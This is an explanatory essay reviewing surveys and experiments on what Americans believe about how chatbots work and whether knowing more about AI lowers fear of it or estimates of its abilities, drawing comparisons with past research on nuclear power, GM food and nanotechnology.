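Learning that a chatbot predicts tokens can change people's minds only if they believed something else first, and most Americans apparently do. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults. About 30 percent used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 percent had never tried one. The pollsters' write-up focused on attitudes to AI, but they released the full dataset. In *How do people think AI works*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) used it to examine what people knew.

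| Question | Most accurate answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Mainly play video games (5%); control robots (5%); manage spreadsheets (4%) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote down rules (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What happens when a chatbot answers? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%); it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%); a person in the background writes the answer (6%) |
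| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

The 28 percent figure probably overstates how many people know how a chatbot answers. The four options account for all respondents, so people who had no idea apparently had to pick one. If only a tenth of those people guessed correctly, about 20 percent of respondents actually knew. Some of the 6 percent who chose a human writer may also have clicked carelessly, since each of the odd answers to the first question drew 4 or 5 percent.

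At least 11 percent must have got the question about learning right and the question about answering wrong. The two answers are compatible, because someone can believe that an AI system learned from millions of books and that it looks up answers in stored copies of them.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots answer. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the right option and 44 percent chose the database option. On hallucination, 49 percent of users were right, compared with 52 percent of non-users, though a three-point gap could easily be chance in groups of this size. Frequent users, graduates and younger people did do better on how AI learns.

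### In people's own words

The 45 percent chose the database from a list, but answers vary much more when people have to describe AI in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). Another 5 percent named something like a library or an encyclopedia. Only 3 percent described something that combines materials into a new whole, as a painter does, which is arguably closer to what an LLM does. One participant mentioned "a computer predicting the next word".

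So about one person in seven thought of looking things up without a prompt, compared with nearly half of those who saw it on a list. The questions differed in other ways too, and Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, not chatbots. Still, many people probably have no settled idea of how a chatbot works and pick the most familiar option when a pollster asks. A lesson might replace such a loose idea quite easily, but it might also change little, because the idea wasn't guiding what they did.

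The metaphors also shifted over time from computers and search engines toward teachers, friends and assistants. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score the wording, and found that human-like metaphors became 34 percent more frequent while the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. A metaphor is weak evidence of what someone literally believes.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews with chatbot users in the US and India, reports that people lack clear words for how a chatbot processes information, so they use "thinking" and "reading" instead. Someone who says that ChatGPT is thinking may therefore not be claiming that it has a mind.

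People are also confused about chatbots' memory. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports on a January 2025 Elon University survey of a nationally representative sample of 500 American LLM users. Of these users, 69 percent thought the LLM they used most acted as if it learned from its encounters with them at least a small amount of the time. Some products save notes about their users, so these people could have described the behavior correctly but misunderstood its cause. Lin cites user studies in which people misunderstood what the different kinds of memory store, and others in which they confused generating text with searching for it.

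### What the wrong pictures would lead someone to expect

Someone who thinks that a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database would overestimate its reliability and underestimate its range. She should expect its facts to be as good as the records they come from, the same question to get the same answer every time, and a missing record to produce something like "not found". She would have no reason to suspect that it might cite a court case that never happened. She should also expect it to be useless for anything nobody has written down yet, such as a birthday poem about her own dog or the proofs of open mathematical problems that AI systems produced in November 2026.

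She has probably seen a chatbot write something new, so she may hold a looser version of the picture, like the participant in Cheng and colleagues' study who said AI was as "if google pretended to be a human". That version is partly right. Lin points out that deployed products often include retrieval systems, which find documents and add them to the model's context, and that models reproduce some of their training text word for word. A user who had watched her chatbot search the web and link to its sources could reasonably have chosen the database. Her mistake would be the word "exact", because the model still generates its answer token by token after reading the sources and can misreport them.

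The 21 percent who chose a script picked a fairly good description of ELIZA. They should expect a chatbot to have a narrow range of replies and to give stock answers to anything unusual, so they would underestimate what a modern chatbot can do. They would also overestimate how much control the company has over what it says. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, they would have to conclude that somebody at the company had written it.

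The belief that programmers wrote the rules chatbots follow, which a third of the public holds, could have a similar effect on fear. It is reassuring in one way, because if it were true, an engineer could find the rule behind a bad answer and delete it. An accurate lesson about how chatbots are trained would remove that reason to feel safe.

Someone who believed a human was writing a chatbot's replies would expect real understanding and perhaps sympathy, and would hesitate to type anything embarrassing.

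None of these pictures easily explains why a chatbot sometimes produces nonsense. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a computer science background or a lot of experience treated them as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, and found them uncanny and frightening.

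### Does the database picture cause too much trust?

Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot is looking up verified facts are likely to trust it more than they should. This inference is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Since the dataset is public, anyone can check whether people who chose the database answer view AI more favorably than those who chose next-word guessing. That comparison would be worth making, but without a record of which of a chatbot's answers people accept, it couldn't show that their trust was excessive.

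Other polls suggest that the link can't be very strong. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49 percent said only some of the time and 27 percent said hardly ever. These figures had barely changed since April 2025. Even if all of the 21 percent were among the 45 percent who believe in a database, more than half of the believers in a database would not trust AI most of the time, though they might still trust it more than other people do.

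Cheng and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they also measured trust in AI. The metaphors that best predicted trust and willingness to use AI were "god" and "brain", which went with more of both, and "thief", which went with less. "Search engine" was one of the most common metaphors but not one of the strongest predictors, as it probably would have been if thinking of AI as a way of looking things up greatly increased trust.

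Interviews give a somewhat different impression. CNTI (2026) found that few of the chatbot users it interviewed knew much about how chatbots work, but the users generally trusted chatbots, and trusted them more than the news media. The interviewees had already chosen to use chatbots, and there were too few of them to show how common this attitude is. Among Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53 percent told Pew Research Center they had at least some trust in the summaries, but only 6 percent trusted them a lot.

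### Judging particular answers

People who say they distrust AI in general may still believe a specific answer it gives. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with an LLM's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Two groups of experiments used difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and a third used trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

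On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models' answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probability, which is the probability the network gave to the letter it chose, was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the network had computed about its own reliability.

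Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Although they overestimated the model, they would have done slightly better by never overruling it.

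The way Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions may exaggerate how much people overestimate chatbots. They selected questions so that the models' confidence was spread roughly evenly from unsure to nearly certain, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot gets 85 of 100 everyday questions right. If a researcher picks 100 questions on which it gets 55 right, and the user guesses 80, she looks badly overconfident even though her general opinion of the chatbot was accurate. The finding that people have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more reliable, because that measure doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right. It also matters more to users, who have to decide which answers to check.

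Information about the particular answer helped. In further experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. But their own choices of answer didn't improve, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't work out a better one.

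### "Smarter than you are"

Rainie reports that in the Elon University survey, 49 percent of LLM users thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26 percent who thought the models were a lot smarter. Another 18 percent said they were about equally smart, 20 percent said the models were less smart, and 14 percent didn't know. The 49 percent figure is the one people most easily mistake for proof that users overestimate LLMs.

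The survey did not define "smart" or test the users or the models, so the answers can't be checked for accuracy. On some tasks the 49 percent would clearly be right. Steyvers and colleagues mention earlier research in which online workers without specialist knowledge got about 35 percent on questions like theirs. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent on a selection that included an unusually large share of the questions it was unsure about. By that standard, most people would have been correct to call even an old and rather weak model smarter than themselves. But a nurse thinking about how to calm a frightened patient could just as correctly have called the model less smart.

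The answers also depend on how smart people think they are. LLM users with college degrees were more likely than other users to say the models were a lot less smart than themselves. They may have judged the models more harshly, rated themselves more highly, or actually been better at the tasks they used the models for.

Another result from the survey is better evidence of a problem, though it does not directly concern intelligence. Twenty-three percent of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information from an LLM, and more than half of those said it had not happened very often. These are self-reports, so they leave out mistakes that users never noticed.

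### Underestimation

Evidence that people underestimate AI is more scattered, and most of it is indirect. None of the studies here compared ordinary people's expectations with what the chatbots of late 2026 can do. Steyvers and colleagues tested models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so people whose expectations haven't kept up could now be underestimating chatbots instead.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people wrongly rejected the AI's judgment when it was confident that someone was lying. Participants who thought they outperformed the AI departed further from its judgments, but familiarity with machine learning showed no significant relationship with how far they departed. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowing the technology makes people rely on it more sensibly, though familiarity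 is a loose measure of knowledge and the task was very different from ordinary chatbot use.

People can also read a chatbot as less certain than its own word use suggests. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal (2026) found that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80 percent, while people take it to mean about 65 percent. Whether this makes people underestimate the chatbot depends on how often the "likely" events happen. If they happen 65 percent of the time, the chatbot is overconfident and people's interpretation is accurate.

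People can judge an AI system's ability correctly and still misjudge how much it will help them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared easy and difficult versions of everyday tasks, such as naming one Olympic medalist or naming five, and found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy ones. For example, a chatbot can name the color made by mixing black and white, but most people could answer "gray" in less time than it takes to type the question.

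Experience doesn't reliably correct these errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows for both overestimates and underestimates of AI and argues that they can persist because an AI system's true capability is hard to learn even with feedback. It cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human. In a study described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people also misjudged how well they had done on logic problems with an AI system's help.

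*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests one reason the same person might make both kinds of mistake. Participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own, and they expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't. Chatbots' abilities are much more uneven than people's, so this assumption works badly for them, though it is reasonable for people taking school exams. A user who sees a chatbot write an excellent cover letter may trust it with her tax return, while someone who sees it invent a book title may never ask it to check his code.

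## Whether people who know more about AI fear it less or rate it lower

If a lack of knowledge makes people fear AI or overestimate it, people who know more should fear it less or rate it lower. Researchers can check this without teaching anyone about AI by giving a large group a test of AI knowledge and a questionnaire about their views of AI, then comparing the answers of high and low scorers.

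Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) examined this question in unusual detail in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. As marketing researchers, they mainly wanted to know which consumers are most willing to use AI, but they also measured fear of AI and estimates of its capability. In four polls, between 64 and 74 percent of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

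### What the tests ask

Tully and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests. For the first, they drafted 47 questions and kept 25 after asking data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT for criticism. Some are technical, such as what training data is for. Others concern privacy rules, cloud storage or social media, and one question asks whether a text message typed to a friend is mainly the result of an algorithm. For the second test, they had Claude and ChatGPT write questions for 17 published "competencies" in AI literacy and chose the best question for each. One question asks which of four things AI does not power, and the correct answer is a basic calculator.

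Both tests measure general knowledge about AI and digital technology, of which the mechanism of LLMs is at most a small part. Neither has a question about how a chatbot produces an answer, so someone could get full marks without having heard of tokens. On the last question of the 17-item test, the correct choice for the best description of AI systems is "They are programmed by computer code," and "They are programmed using data" is scored as wrong. Someone who had learned that an LLM's behavior comes from weights set in training might well pick the second answer and lose the point.

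Some questions also give points for a particular opinion. When the 17-item test asks where AI typically excels, "pattern recognition" is the right answer and "creativity" is wrong. Anyone who thinks AI is highly creative loses a point, which should make high scorers look slightly less impressed by AI than they are.

### Less fear, but a higher opinion of what AI can do

Study 5 bears most directly on the claim. Tully and colleagues gave the 17-item test to 1,000 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants scored 12.6 on average and also answered several sets of questions on seven-point scales. The correlations in the last column follow from the published statistics. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

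| Outcome | Example of what participants rated | One more right answer | Five more right answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans" | −0.09 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Capability estimate | How capable AI is of composing a song | +0.07 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Sense of magic | "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" | −0.13 | −0.65 | −0.21 |
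| Awe | "I feel that I am witness to something grand" | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Receptivity | Whether AI products make life easier | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

In these results, people who knew more about AI were a little less afraid of it, which fits the claim about fear. But they also thought it could do more, which is the opposite of the claim about intelligence.

Both differences are small. About two thirds of the participants probably scored within 2.3 points of the average, so five right answers roughly separate a weak score of 10 from a strong one of 15. A gap that wide predicts a difference in fear of less than half a point. Test scores account for a little over 1 percent of the variation in fear. In a random pair of participants, the higher scorer would be less afraid only about 54 percent of the time. The real relationship may be somewhat stronger, because 17 questions measure knowledge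 imprecisely, which weakens the measured correlation.

Study 5 also measured only four specific fears: that AI will make people lose their humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, and make people lose the ability to connect with each other. The scale didn't cover scams, surveillance or wrongful arrests, so someone with a low score could still fear those.

Participants rated AI's capability at seven tasks: composing a song, recommending a gift, recommending music, writing a news article, playing the piano, driving a car and piloting a plane. AI systems could already do most of these in some form when the paper appeared, so the higher ratings were probably more accurate, which would mean that the people who knew least about AI were underestimating it.

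In a smaller survey that followed Study 6, Tully and colleagues asked 203 people how capable AI is of 26 tasks, including predicting whether a joke is funny and recommending a romantic partner. Scores on the 25-item test had no detectable relationship with the ratings. A survey this small could easily have missed a link as weak as the one in Study 5, so the two results don't really conflict. Neither result supports the idea that people who know more about AI rate it lower.

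In Study 5, higher scorers found AI less magical but more capable, whereas Weizenbaum expected that explaining a program would remove both its magic and its appearance of intelligence. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, also conflates the two when it warns that stressing the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. That could happen, but the people in Study 5 who were most inclined to call AI magical had low scores on average, and low scorers rated AI as less capable.

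### From magic to willingness

Low scorers were more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, yet they were slightly more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues explain this in the following way:

1. AI systems now do things that people associate with human traits. For example, a system can predict which jokes people will find funny.
2. Someone who doesn't know how this works may suppose that the system has a sense of humor, and the performance seems magical. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how a system might do it without finding anything funny.
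3. The sense of magic produces awe.
4. Awe makes people want to use AI, and this outweighs their doubts and fears.

They found lower receptivity among people with more knowledge in all seven studies, although Study 7 also found the opposite for some tasks.

| Study | Participants | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change for one more right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | None; an index of AI talent | Agreement with four favorable statements about AI | Not comparable; countries with more talent were less receptive |
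| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 items | How far they would let a chatbot write four assignments (five-point scale) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 items | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (five-point scale) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | 25 items | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (seven-point scale) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 items | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (seven-point scale) | −0.04 |
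| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 items | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (seven-point scale) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 items | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (seven-point scale) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

Study 1 estimated a country's AI literacy partly from how many people there have AI-related job titles, which is a poor measure of what the average citizen knows. In Study 2, students who knew more about AI may have been more reluctant to hand in machine-written essays for reasons unrelated to whether AI seemed magical, such as knowing that they might get caught. Study 4 provides stronger evidence because its participants resembled the US population and were choosing who should do jobs such as planning a date or training new employees.

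The evidence for the middle of the path is weaker than the evidence for its two ends. In Study 4, ratings of magic accounted for only about 10 to 30 percent of the statistical link between literacy and receptivity. In Study 5, ratings of magic and awe together accounted for roughly half of it or more. The researchers also measured all of these at about the same time, so it is unclear which came first. People who already love AI products may agree that AI seems magical, or that "I have goosebumps and gasp," out of enthusiasm. These studies also didn't ask participants whether they thought AI had feelings or a sense of humor, so the step about human traits is an inference.

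Tully and colleagues tried to change how magical AI seemed to people. In a supplementary study, 1,032 people read about AI-generated music and said how likely they were to use AI to write a birthday song for a friend. Half read a description full of words such as "enchanting" and "wonder", and the other half read about speed and efficiency. If seeing AI as magical drives the link between low AI literacy and receptivity to AI, the first description should have strengthened that link. The link was a little stronger in that group, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

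### When the task does not seem to need a human

Study 7 provides better evidence for the theory. Tully and colleagues had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, each pair from one line of work. Only one task in each pair called for traits that people regard as distinctly human. The cooking pair was inventing a fusion dish that represents a cultural heritage and scaling up a recipe for six people to serve a hundred. The health care pair was counseling dying patients and analyzing test results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see only one kind of task and asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI system to handle it.

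Five more right answers predicted 0.6 points less preference for AI on tasks that seemed to need human traits, such as counseling the dying, and 0.4 points more on other tasks, such as reading test results. So people who knew more didn't reject AI in general.

According to the fitted lines, people with 15 right answers rated AI about 2.1 points higher on the tasks that didn't seem to need human traits than on those that did, while people with four right answers rated the two kinds almost the same. This could be because AI seems equally magical to low scorers whatever it does, as the theory holds. But random guessing on 17 questions with four options each also produces a score of about four. People who click carelessly would also rate both kinds of task about the same, so some careless clicking could produce a similar pattern. Two questions at the start screened out people who weren't paying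 attention, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

If the pattern is real, knowledge mainly helps people tell tasks apart. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that gave some participants an AI assistant with several functions and others one with a single function. Participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge perceived a larger difference between the two assistants. That analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation in a new sample, but it suggests that asking whether knowledge raises or lowers people's estimates may be too crude, since someone could correctly raise one estimate and lower another.

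### Knowledge that people credit themselves with

Most studies of AI literacy and anxiety ask people to rate their own knowledge. A typical item, from *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), is "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." Tully and colleagues' question about the calculator tests much the same ability, but a person can agree with the statement and still get the question wrong. *How to Assess AI Literacy* compared teachers' answers to 15 self-report items and 25 test questions, and its title describes the two measures as misaligned.

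Self-rated AI literacy tends to have a stronger relationship with fear than tested knowledge does. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of −0.43 between literacy and anxiety among 1,482 students, using a literacy scale that was probably self-rated. The correlation was −0.25 among the students in *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, a physiotherapy study, and −0.18 among the 335 trainee teachers in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*. In Tully and colleagues' Study 5, the correlation between tested knowledge and fear was −0.11. Literacy would account for about 19 percent of the variation in anxiety among the nursing students, compared with about 1 percent of the variation in fear in Study 5.

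Self-rating may not explain the whole gap, since these studies used different groups and different questions about anxiety, but there is good reason to think it explains some of it. The nursing students' literacy scores had a correlation of 0.51 with their self-efficacy, their belief that they can use AI successfully. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of 25,251 university students and found a correlation of 0.50. The relationship was stronger in studies that used the researchers' own self-report scales than in studies that used objective tests. Self-rated literacy therefore at least partly measures confidence, which the more anxious nursing students tended to lack.

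The closest meta-analyses address related questions, not whether people who know more about AI fear it less. Wan and colleagues analyzed self-efficacy. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* found a moderate average level of anxiety across five studies. It excluded most other studies because they reported correlations without the average scores needed for the analysis. An average doesn't show whether health workers who knew more about AI were less anxious.

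Self-rated and tested AI literacy can correlate with attitudes to AI in opposite directions. Among the trainee teachers, self-rated literacy had a correlation of 0.29 with positive attitudes. In Study 5, tested literacy had a correlation of −0.07 with receptivity, which was measured partly with attitude-like items, such as whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

*AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* also measures positive and negative attitudes separately, because someone can find AI useful and still fear its effects. People with higher AI literacy tended to have more positive attitudes (0.29) and, to a lesser degree, fewer negative ones (−0.15). Someone who learns about AI may become more hopeful about it and still worry.

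### More use, about as much pessimism

The best American figures on changes over time come from the Pew Research Center, but they measure use and awareness rather than knowledge. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 49 percent said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33 percent who said in August 2024 that they had ever used one. The change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because the new question leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots also rose, from 28 to 44 percent.

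People didn't become more trusting over the same period. The share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent, and the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly stayed at 59 percent. In 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent expected a positive effect. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance also fell between two waves of a survey conducted in German, French and Italian.

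Young adults are the clearest example of a group that uses AI more and is also more likely to expect harm from it. Two thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among the younger group, 48 percent expect AI to harm society, compared with 35 percent of the older group, who are much more likely to say they aren't sure.

Pew's breakdown by awareness looks rather like the result for the trainee teachers:

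| Heard or read about AI | Expect a positive effect on society | Equally positive and negative | Expect a negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 32% | 39% | 8% |
| A little | 13% | 31% | 41% | 16% |

People who have heard a lot about AI are more optimistic but hardly less pessimistic. Most of the difference is that fewer of them have no opinion. The same is true when people predict AI's effect on themselves. Of those who have heard a lot, 29 percent expect it to be positive, compared with 17 percent of those who have heard a little, while 31 percent of each group expect it to be negative.

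Using a chatbot is not the same as understanding it, so none of this shows that understanding fails to calm people. Users see the chatbot's answer but not the tokens, probabilities and training that produced it. In the Searchlight survey, regular users were no better than other people at saying what happens when a chatbot answers. Users do learn what the product can do for them and where it fails, which could raise or lower their estimate of its capabilities. They also spend more time with its conversational style, which sounds much more human than a list of probabilities.

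Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US residents and found that a majority saw some possibility that ChatGPT has subjective experiences. People who used it more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it. The headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* overstates the main finding as "Most people say yes", since a person who thinks consciousness very unlikely still sees some possibility of it.

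The link with use may arise because long conversations make a chatbot seem conscious, or because people who sense a mind in it come back more often. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, which the University of Waterloo lists as future work. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined whether such beliefs affect trust, so its experiment isn't a replication of the result on use. The experiment did separate experience from intelligence, which matters because a frequent user may be learning about a chatbot's intelligence while only guessing about its experience.

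### What else could explain the correlations

People who know more about AI differ from other people in many ways, and any of these differences could affect their attitudes. In Study 3, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. High scorers on the AI test were also more likely to be men and readier to adopt new technology. The link between AI literacy and lower use remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for these differences. They reported no similar check for fear or capability ratings in Study 5, only simple comparisons with test scores. Education, gender or a general readiness to adopt new technology might therefore explain some of the lower fear among people who know more about AI.

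Gender could account for about a fifth of the 7-point gap in optimism between people who have heard a lot about AI and those who have heard a little, according to a rough estimate from Pew's figures. Men are more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI (55 percent against 41) and to expect it to have a positive effect on society (22 percent against 11). If half the population were men and hearing about AI had no effect on anyone's optimism, the group that had heard a lot would still include more men, so 17.3 percent of it would be optimists, compared with 15.9 percent of those who had heard a little, a gap of 1.4 points.

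Income could work the same way. Among Americans with higher incomes, 60 percent have heard a lot about AI and 23 percent expect it to benefit society, compared with 44 and 14 percent of those with lower incomes. A well-paid lawyer with savings may worry less about automation than a call center worker does, even if both know the same things about LLMs. However, income wasn't associated with test scores in Study 3, so it may matter more for awareness than for tested knowledge.

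Such a correction weakened the association in Tully and colleagues' comparison of countries. Before any adjustment, doubling a country's AI talent score predicted about 6 percentage points less receptivity. After they adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, the difference fell below 4 percentage points.

Interest and temperament are harder to measure, and either could lead people both to learn about AI and to fear it less. Uğur and Dursun (2025) found that anxiety about AI depends more on psychological dispositions and experience with technology than on demographics. Adjusting only for age, gender and income would therefore not rule out some of the most likely alternative explanations.

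Fear can also affect knowledge. Someone who finds AI upsetting may avoid reading about it and so know little, which would make ignorance look like the cause of the fear. Fear may also lead people to study AI. *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students’ AI literacy* hypothesizes that anxiety increases AI literacy because anxious students pay closer attention to the risks and limits of AI systems. If many people react this way, a correlation between knowledge and fear would understate how much knowledge calms people, since the well-informed group would include people who learned about AI because they were afraid.

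Tully and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these possibilities by teaching people about AI, reasoning that AI literacy is hard to change quickly and that lessons have to suit what each learner already knows. A brief explanation of next-token prediction covers much less than their tests did, and other researchers have run experiments with explanations of that kind.

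## Knowledge and fear in earlier technologies

Long before chatbots, researchers studied whether people who knew more about nuclear power, genetic engineering or nanotechnology were less afraid of them. Hardly anyone thinks these technologies have minds, so this research offers evidence about fear and acceptance but very little about overestimated intelligence.

### The deficit model and its critics

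The deficit model is the view that people fear a technology because they don't understand it, and that teaching them removes the fear. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) trace it to a time when scientists and governments in North America and Europe wanted to know why the public was losing faith in science as a "force for good", and scientists faced possible funding cuts. Surveys in the 1980s then showed that most people knew little textbook science, which seemed to explain the loss of faith. From 1988, pollsters measured this knowledge with true-or-false statements such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria".

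The sociologist Brian Wynne became the best-known critic of this view through his study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. He discusses the study in *Misunderstanding Science?* (1996), which he edited with Alan Irwin. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive cesium on the Cumbrian hills, and the government restricted sheep sales. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, because cesium soon becomes locked into clay soils. But the hills have acidic, peaty soils, where plants kept taking up the cesium, and the restrictions lasted for years. Scientists also tested a remedy on sheep in fenced plots, ignoring farmers who told them that hill sheep do badly when penned in.

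The farmers might well have failed a quiz on radioactivity, but they had good reasons for their distrust, having watched experts make confident mistakes about land and animals that the farmers knew better. Wynne concluded that what looks like ignorance is often a judgment about whether an institution deserves trust, which learning more science wouldn't change. Similarly, someone who fears AI because she distrusts the companies that sell it may learn how language models work and still distrust those companies as much as before.

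### A small link that keeps turning up

Allum and colleagues reanalyzed 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 to 2004, to find out how knowledge and attitudes are related in general. After adjusting for age, gender and education, they found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a science quiz were on average 0.08 standard deviations more favorable to science and technology, a very small difference.

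The size of the link depended on what people knew and what they were judging. The figures below follow from the published coefficients.

| Attitude toward | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetic medicine (very uncertain) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified (GM) food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
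| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

For GM food, knowing some genetics predicted approval better than knowing science in general. This mildly supports the claim about LLMs, since a lesson on next-token prediction also teaches about one particular technology. However, the association, at 0.07, is still tiny. The negative figure for environmental science could reflect reasonable disagreement by well-informed people, because one of the statements counted as favorable was that science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life".

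An average near zero can also hide strong opinions on both sides. Allum and colleagues cite a British study by Martin and Tait in which high levels of knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes to agricultural biotechnology.

Defenders of the deficit model can cite the small positive link, which recurs too regularly to dismiss as an accident. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied 149,014 people in 144 countries and found the link in every country except Morocco. After they adjusted for income, schooling and other differences, it was 0.16, close to the 0.14 in the earlier analysis.

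However, Sturgis and colleagues measured knowledge with only three questions, taken from a survey designed for other purposes. Respondents said whether studying diseases is part of science, whether they had heard of vaccines, and how well they had understood a definition of science the interviewer had just read out. The researchers themselves call the scale "sub-optimal". The attitude questions were about whether science benefits people, and someone can believe that it does and still fear nuclear power.

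### Giving people information

Surveys like these can't show that knowledge produces approval. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) addressed this problem with an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 Americans received only a brief definition of it. Of those who had already heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81 percent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

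But the people who had heard of nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet. Knowing about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those other worries, so some other trait probably made these people both less worried about risk and more curious about technology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan says that earlier polls "have been confusing cause with effect", because enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies first. The same objection applies to the correlations between AI literacy and lower fear.

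About 350 other participants read the definition and two more paragraphs. One paragraph listed benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and the other listed possible risks, such as particles that do harm when people breathe them in and invisible monitoring devices. On a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more benefit relative to risk, these readers averaged 2.65, and the people who hadn't read the two extra paragraphs averaged 2.66.

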